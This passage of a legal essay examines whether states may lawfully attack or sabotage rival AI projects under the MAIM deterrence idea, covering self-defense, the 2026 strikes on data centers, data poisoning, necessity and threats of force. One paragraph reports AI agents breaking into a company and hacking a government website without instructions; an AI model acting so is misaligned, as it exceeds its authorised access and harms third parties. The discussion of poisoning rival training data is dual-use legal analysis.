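However, that is weak evidence of a new legal right. Macron's response shows that a leader can approve of a strike's purpose and still deny that the strike was lawful, so political support is a poor measure of legal belief. The attackers in 1981 and 2025 also claimed self-defense, and in 2025 Israel explicitly called the threat imminent. Under the reasoning in *Nicaragua*, these claims tend to confirm the old rule. Khachatryan accuses the Trump administration of abandoning any pretense of legal compliance in 2026. If he is right, the administration was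 not relying on a looser test, so its conduct adds little to the case for one.

States can revise the law of self-defense when they want to. The day after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Security Council unanimously reaffirmed the right of self-defense, and many governments then supported or joined the war in Afghanistan. Partly for that reason, claims of a right to use force against armed groups abroad became more widely accepted. States have made no comparable change for force against weapons programs. They have broken the Caroline test more often and with less diplomatic backlash, but they have not agreed on a different one. That could change if future attackers keep describing capabilities as imminent attacks and nobody objects.

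### How far does the nuclear analogy go?

Even if the Iran strikes had created a right to attack nuclear programs, that right would not automatically cover AI. A bomb program makes a weapon, while an AI project produces a general technology that mostly serves civilians. Nuclear technology has civilian uses too, but uranium enriched to 90 percent has few, and inspectors can measure enrichment.

Iraq and Iran were also both parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without nuclear weapons that join it promise not to make them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which can report violations to the Security Council. A breach of the treaty is not an armed attack and does not by itself permit anyone to use force. No comparable treaty limits superintelligence, so a state that begins an intelligence recursion crosses no agreed threshold. It would be odd if that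 state had less protection from attack than one that had broken the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Without a treaty, the threatened state has no inspectors to send and no established procedure for complaints. This helps its case in that it may run out of peaceful options sooner. But it also has less reliable evidence, which weakens its claim that force is necessary.

Hendrycks and Khoja think states don't need a precise threshold. If a rival state were running an intelligence recursion with a huge number of AIs, they say disruption would "clearly be warranted." They defend ambiguity for less obvious cases. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack on critical infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, yet the threat still seems to deter rivals. They add that domestic law constrains people even though it relies on vague words such as "reasonable."

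The point about deterrence is persuasive, since a rival may well be more cautious if it doesn't know exactly what would trigger an attack. The legal comparison is less persuasive. "Reasonable" works in domestic law largely because a court decides what it means after hearing both sides, whereas under MAIM the state that feels threatened would decide for itself and then attack.

A new rule would also have to apply to every state. If the United States may strike a Chinese project because it might produce superintelligence, China may strike an American one for the same reason. These two countries have the most advanced AI and are among those the rule would affect most, so their acceptance would matter a great deal. Either government could easily claim this right for itself, but it is very hard to imagine either conceding it to the other.

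### Data centers in wartime

In 2026 states began bombing data centers, the kind of building that a maiming attack would target. On March 1 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a third in Bahrain was damaged soon afterward. The Intercept (2026) calls these the first deliberate attacks on private-sector data centers in military history and describes them as retaliation for the American and Israeli campaign. Banking and food-delivery apps failed across the region. Six months later Amazon still could not restore access to data at two of the sites.

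The legal debate about these attacks concerns the law of armed conflict, which governs how states fight once a conflict exists. Under that law an attacker may target only military objectives. Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt explain in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* that a data center becomes one if it meets two conditions:

- its use, or its intended future use, makes an effective contribution to military action
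- destroying or disabling it would give the attacker a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time

A data center that runs military AI or processes battlefield intelligence would qualify as a military target. A contract between its owner and an army would not be enough, because the building itself must serve the military. If in doubt, the attacker must treat the building as civilian.

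Iranian state television said the strikes were meant "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy. An attacker has to establish that role before it fires. Klonowska and Schmitt, as well as Buzatu (2026) in *Bombing Clouds*, point out that no public evidence shows the Amazon sites did military work. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls the attacks likely war crimes. Buzatu adds that cloud companies move work between sites and conceal what runs where, so an outsider can rarely tell which algorithms are running in a building. A state looking for a rival's recursion would have the same difficulty.

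Many data centers serve both soldiers and civilians. The United States and Israel hold that military use of part of a building makes the whole building a target, and that the attacker need not count damage to its civilian parts as collateral harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross would count that damage and require the attacker to limit it where feasible, for instance by using a cyber operation instead of a bomb. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* would assess the building, the servers and the data separately. The choice between these views could determine whether bombing an AI laboratory's shared data center was lawful, even during a war.

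### Russia and Ukraine

The next attacks came in a war already more than four years old. From late September 2026, Russia hit data centers belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies. Its Defense Ministry said the centers "process and transmit intelligence data for the Ukrainian Armed Forces," as Meduza reported in *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a 'mandatory digital detox'* (2026). In October, Ukrainian drones struck three centers belonging to Yandex, often called Russia's Google, and then others serving the bank Sberbank and the social network VKontakte. President Volodymyr Zelensky explained that Russia had been hitting Ukrainian data centers and "We hit back," as quoted in Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a 'forced digital detox'* (2026).

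Milanovic and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers as Military Objectives*, examine both sides' justifications and four legal questions that the attacks raise. Russia's stated reason is of the right kind under the two conditions above, because processing military intelligence is a military use. Russia would still need evidence for each building. Its ministry joked the next day about a "digital detox", which suggests that cutting civilians off was at least part of the appeal.

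Ukraine's stated reason, retaliation, is legally weaker. Ukraine and Russia are both parties to the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which forbids reprisals against civilian objects, so retaliation cannot justify hitting a center that does no military work. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* reports Schmitt's view that economic damage is not enough either, because the attacker must judge each target individually and gain a genuinely military advantage. *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) describes the strikes as part of a campaign against Russia's economy. But Zelensky said he could not give all the details, and Ukraine may have had evidence of military use that it did not publish. According to Just Security, he did give a military reason for striking Russian retail warehouses, saying that they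 supplied parts for drones.

These attacks come closer to MAIM in their effects than anything before them. The Yandex center at Sasovo housed two of the company's three supercomputers, and the Sberbank site was also an AI hub. ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the Russian internet activist Mikhail Klimarev as saying that the strikes set Russia "far behind in the AI race." Most experts expected repairs to take months or years. A few drones with fairly small warheads can evidently do serious damage to a national AI program. But Kyiv did not say that it was trying to prevent superintelligence, and it did not need to show that a Russian attack was imminent, because Russia had invaded in 2022.

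### A lawful target is not a reason to start a war

The Caroline test belongs to the law on resort to force, which governs whether a state may use force at all. Klonowska and Schmitt leave that question aside when they analyze the Amazon strikes, because the law of armed conflict binds aggressor and victim equally. For example, a Ukrainian data center that processes military intelligence may be a lawful target, even though a Russian strike on it is part of an unlawful invasion.

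Suppose two states were already at war and one was training an advanced model for its armed forces. The other might lawfully bomb the data center, if the expected military use was definite enough and the harm to civilians was not excessive. It would not have to show that superintelligence was near or that its enemy planned some new attack. This consequence of the 2026 debate matters for AI companies that work with the military, but it applies only when the states are already at war.

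Klonowska and Schmitt conclude that Iran's bombardment of the Emirates and Bahrain itself began an armed conflict with both countries. A missile strike on a rival's AI project in peacetime would also begin one. The attacker would need both a right to use force and a target that met the definition of a military objective. A strike on a laboratory training a civilian model, in a country at peace, might well fail both requirements.

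## Does the test govern covert sabotage and threats?

The Caroline test sets a condition for self-defense, which a government needs to invoke only if its act would otherwise be an unlawful use of force. A missile strike on a rival's data center would be such an act, while spying on it would not, and much of what MAIM envisages lies between the two. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer cyberattacks to physical ones partly because some leave few traces and could disrupt a project with "minimal diplomatic fallout." If such attacks also fall short of a use of force, a government could carry out much of MAIM without meeting the Caroline test.

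### When does sabotage become force?

Gary Corn of American University and Eric Talbot Jensen of Brigham Young University have come closest to answering that. Their early 2024 article in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* condenses a book chapter on cyber sabotage and the race for AI. They wrote about a year before the MAIM proposal and considered a more ordinary rivalry. China had announced its aim to lead the world in AI by 2030, and its mass collection of data gave it an advantage. Corn and Jensen asked whether the United States could lawfully offset that advantage by corrupting the data or making it unavailable, though they say they are not advocating this.

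They answer that it often could. They think data poisoning (deliberately corrupting the data an AI system learns from) is unlikely to be a use of force, so arguments about imminence "can quickly fall away." They expect the same of the vast majority of cyber operations, even ones that disrupt a system or deny its use.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study of cyber law by an international group of experts, sets out the usual legal standard. It treats a cyber operation as force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical operation that would count as force. Killing people or destroying equipment would normally qualify. Making a model less accurate injures nobody and breaks nothing, at least at first, but it might still qualify if the saboteur could foresee that the model would later run a power grid or a hospital.

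The hard case is Stuxnet, malicious software that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and became public in 2010. Corn and Jensen note that many people consider it a use of force but that no state has said so. This silence is only weak evidence that states think Stuxnet was lawful, since a victim may not want to reveal its weakness or commit itself to a response.

The steps of the MAIM ladder also do not match the legal categories. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage, one of their milder steps, to Stuxnet, but whether an act is a use of force does not depend on whether it is secret. Secretly destroying thousands of a rival's chips could be a use of force, while openly deleting files that the owner restores from a backup probably would not be.

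In 2019 France said it did not rule out that a cyber operation without physical effects could be a use of force, and the Netherlands said the same of operations with a very serious financial or economic impact. Destroying a national AI project that had cost tens of billions of dollars might qualify under either position. Corn and Jensen's conclusion is therefore safer for sabotage that slows a project than for sabotage that ruins it, which MAIM may require.

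They also point out that states have long used sabotage in peacetime. In 1916 German agents blew up a munitions depot in New York harbor, which would plainly be a use of force today. In the early 1980s the United States supplied the Soviet Union with doctored software that Corn and Jensen link to a pipeline disaster. But like Israel's unacknowledged 2007 strike in Syria, such operations are weak evidence of what the law allows, because governments usually hide them.

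### The limits below force

Sabotage that is not a use of force can still be illegal. Under the rule of non-intervention, a state may not coerce another over matters that international law leaves to each state, such as its economic system. Corn and Jensen consider this rule the main limit on operations against China's AI data. In their view, the saboteur's intended outcome matters most. Corrupting data may be coercive if the aim is to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected prerogative. They would judge each case separately, and they think carefully designed operations might not break the rule.

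MAIM makes that defense harder to use. A secret operation that leaves a rival with a worse model may not dictate any choice to the rival's government. Under MAIM, though, governments would make it known that they will sabotage any bid for dominance so that rivals give up the attempt, which looks much more like coercion. A saboteur could reply that a state has no protected freedom to endanger everyone else, but that reply assumes a legal limit on AI development, which would itself need a legal basis.

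Sovereignty is a more disputed limit. States agree that each has authority over its own territory, but they disagree about whether a cyber intrusion can be unlawful simply because it violates that authority. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describes three camps. France and the African Union hold that any unauthorized access to computer systems on a state's territory is a breach. Most Western states find a breach only if the intrusion causes physical damage or loss of functionality, or interferes with inherently governmental functions. Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided taking a clear position.

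The choice matters a great deal for covert tampering. Kurosaki explains that poisoned data causes no physical damage and that the harm to the model may not show for months or years, so a victim that has to prove effects may be unable to. Stealing a model leaves the original working normally. On the French view, both operations are unlawful from the moment of entry. Corn and Jensen analyze non-intervention and do not discuss sovereignty as a separate limit. In 2017, Corn and Robert Taylor had argued that sovereignty is a principle and not a rule that a cyber operation can break. A lawyer from the French or African camp would reject Corn and Jensen's conclusion that precise sabotage might cross no legal threshold.

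Kurosaki expects customary law to move toward the stricter view, because governments that want freedom to enter foreign networks now also want to protect their own models. The United States has the most to lose under either view. If the law lets it covertly tamper with Chinese training runs, the law also lets China do the same to American ones, and Washington would have no clear basis for calling that illegal.

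AI agents might carry out the sabotage, which would further complicate the legal question. EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state* (2026), by Tsvetelina van Benthem, asks what follows if a state's defensive AI attacks another country without its operators' knowledge, and whether a breach of sovereignty requires intent. The question is practical because OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and another OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website without instructions. If a government sent such agents to slow a training run, they might damage a power station instead.

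Corn and Jensen do not discuss the MAIM ladder, and neither does Kurosaki, so the table below extends these rules to it.

| Step on the ladder | Main legal limits | Is self-defense needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | No general ban on peacetime spying, though some states treat any unauthorized access as a breach of sovereignty | No |
| Covert degradation of training | Non-intervention, if it is coercive; sovereignty, depending on the camp | Usually not, unless it causes serious physical damage |
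| Destructive cyberattack | The ban on force, if its scale and effects match those of a physical attack | Yes, if it reaches that level |
| Missile strike | The ban on force | Yes |

### Has the builder broken any rule?

A state whose sabotage broke the rule on intervention or sovereignty might defend it as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, meant to make another state stop breaking international law. Because a countermeasure must respond to an earlier breach, this defense depends on whether building dangerous AI already violates international law.

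Building superintelligence does not, for the most part, seem to breach international law. Corn and Jensen conclude that China's AI development is extremely unlikely to be an armed attack or a use of force, and that in most cases it is not a prohibited intervention either. Even an openly military project would break no general rule, because the International Court of Justice held in *Nicaragua* that only rules a state has accepted limit its armaments. No treaty yet limits superintelligence. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures, including world leaders and Nobel laureates, called for an agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, as reported in Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025). Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that technology leaders' warnings demand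 urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI, but this call for regulation does not show that building superintelligence breaches any rule today.

Some lawyers do find a duty in existing law. An article in Just Security suggests that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow people to develop AI agents on their territory. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden 2025) goes further and argues that states are already obliged to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction, even though scientists disagree about how likely that is. It derives this duty from the right to life and the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying action to prevent irreversible harm.

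If Druzin and colleagues are right, a government that let a full-speed recursion run without serious safeguards could be in breach of international law. But lawyers dispute whether the precautionary principle is a general rule of international law, and the proposed duty is a duty to regulate, so a state could comply with it and still build superintelligence. The duty also wouldn't address a rival that kept its system under perfect control and used it to become dominant, which is half of what MAIM is meant to prevent. A government that wanted to rely on such a breach would also have little precedent to guide it, and Tran (2026) finds in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that theories of responsibility for AI harm across borders are still inadequate.

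Covert sabotage would be hard to justify as a countermeasure even after a clear breach. A state must normally demand compliance and offer to negotiate first, although it may take urgent steps to protect its rights. It must also, as far as possible, choose measures whose effects it can later undo. A government that does not know it is under pressure has no reason to change its behavior, and a model trained on bad data for months is hard to repair. If the accusing state is wrong about the breach, its sabotage is unlawful.

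The victim of a maiming attack would have a stronger case for countermeasures than the attacker. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the rules on state responsibility, says in its commentary (reproduced by ILSA) that countermeasures more easily meet the necessity and proportionality requirements when they concern the same obligation that was breached or a closely related one. If a rival unlawfully sabotaged a state's training runs, that state could therefore argue for interfering with the rival's training runs in return, as long as it did not use force and aimed to stop the sabotage.

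### The plea of necessity

Necessity as an excuse in the law of state responsibility is separate from the necessity requirement that limits self-defense. Article 25 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) allows a state to break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril." The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state or of the international community.

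The plea of necessity is attractive here because it requires neither an armed attack nor a hostile intention. It covers dangers like loss of control, which fits self-defense badly. The plea also has a link to Webster, because the International Law Commission's commentary describes the Caroline affair as really a case of necessity, from a time when the law on force was quite different.

The peril must still be imminent, though the International Court of Justice has read that word fairly generously in this context. In a 1997 case about dams on the Danube, it said that a distant peril may be imminent if it is certain and inevitable. It rejected Hungary's plea because the feared dangers were too uncertain. A government that feared superintelligence would face the same difficulty, because experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is, and even a likely one is not inevitable.

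A state also cannot rely on necessity if it contributed to the danger. The United States and China are the most likely saboteurs, and each would have to explain why its own part in the AI race did not count as contributing. Sabotage must also be the only way to avert the danger, so the plea would fail if export controls or talks still had a reasonable chance of working, much as a claim of self-defense would.

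Necessity would not excuse a missile strike, however strong the case. Article 26 rules out the necessity defense for any act that breaches a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot set it aside even by agreement, and the ban on aggression is a standard example. Lawyers disagree about whether every minor use of force breaches such a norm, so a small destructive cyberattack might leave some room for debate, but bombing a data center would leave very little. A state that has to use force needs Security Council authorization or a valid claim of self-defense, and claiming self-defense raises the dispute over the Caroline test again.

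### May a state threaten to strike?

Deterrence depends on threats, and Article 2(4) bans threats of force as well as force itself. In its advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice (1996) said that if using force in a given case would be illegal "for whatever reason," threatening to use it is illegal too. No state argued otherwise before the Court, including those that defended nuclear deterrence.

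By that reasoning, a threat made under MAIM can be unlawful even if no one carries it out. Suppose a government announces that it will bomb any data center where a rival begins an intelligence recursion. On most readings of self-defense, the bombing would be unlawful if the rival had no plan to attack, so the announcement would be unlawful too. A warning that the government will use force to stop an actual attempt to destroy its nuclear deterrent is much easier to defend, because the force would be a response to an attack.

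The purpose of the threat adds to the legal problem. The International Court of Justice gave the example of threatening force to make a state "follow or not follow certain political or economic paths." Forcing a state to give up a leading technology comes close to that. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that the threat of a maiming attack gives states leverage to demand inspections. Inspections might make everyone safer, but a state may not obtain them by threatening an unlawful strike. Threats at the top of the escalation ladder, which include threats against assets unrelated to AI, would be even harder to reconcile with necessity and proportionality.

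A regime without missiles would avoid much of this. Threatening sabotage that falls short of force is not a threat of force, though it may still be coercive intervention. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, so they could drop them without abandoning their whole proposal. But they would lose the option that is hardest to defend against, since they say above-ground data centers cannot currently withstand hypersonic missiles.

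Defenders of MAIM could reply that states have practiced nuclear deterrence for decades and the International Court of Justice did not condemn it. The Court did expressly decline to pronounce on the "policy of deterrence." It also said, by its president's casting vote, that it could not decide whether threatening or using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in extreme self-defense, when a state's survival was at stake. Governments that see superintelligence as a threat to their survival will find that passage useful. But the passage presupposes self-defense, and the deterrence the Court described aims to discourage military aggression, whereas MAIM aims to discourage states from building a technology.

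Another reply is that threats do less harm than attacks and may prevent them. The lawyer Romana Sadurska argued in 1988 that the law should therefore sometimes tolerate a threat even if the force threatened would be illegal. This makes some sense as policy, and states often let threats pass without protest. But it is hard to reconcile with what the Court said in 1996.

A better defense is that the conduct is too ambiguous to count as a threat. The Court said that whether a signaled intention to use force is a threat "depends upon various factors," and it did not treat possessing nuclear weapons as a threat in itself. In *Nicaragua* it found that American military maneuvers near the Nicaraguan border were not a threat of force in the circumstances. Developing the means to disable data centers, or saying that a recursion would have "serious consequences," might likewise not be a threat.

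A vaguely worded warning can still be an unlawful threat of force. In 2000 the Surinamese navy told the crew of an oil rig to leave disputed waters within 12 hours or "the consequences will be yours." An arbitral tribunal later held that this was such a threat, even though the navy had not mentioned weapons. By that standard, telling a named rival to shut down a particular training run by Friday would probably be a threat too, however mild the language.

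Legal caution conflicts with the advice to keep MAIM stable. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spell out the escalation ladder in advance so that nobody misreads an attack. But the clearer a government is about when it would fire missiles, the more its statement looks like a threat. The government could promise to act only "in accordance with the Charter," but a rival that read the Charter strictly would then have little to fear during the months when MAIM is supposed to restrain it.

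An unlawful threat is not an armed attack, so the threatened state could not respond with force, but it could take countermeasures. A government that openly threatened to bomb a rival's AI project might therefore give the rival a legal justification for sabotage that the government itself lacked.
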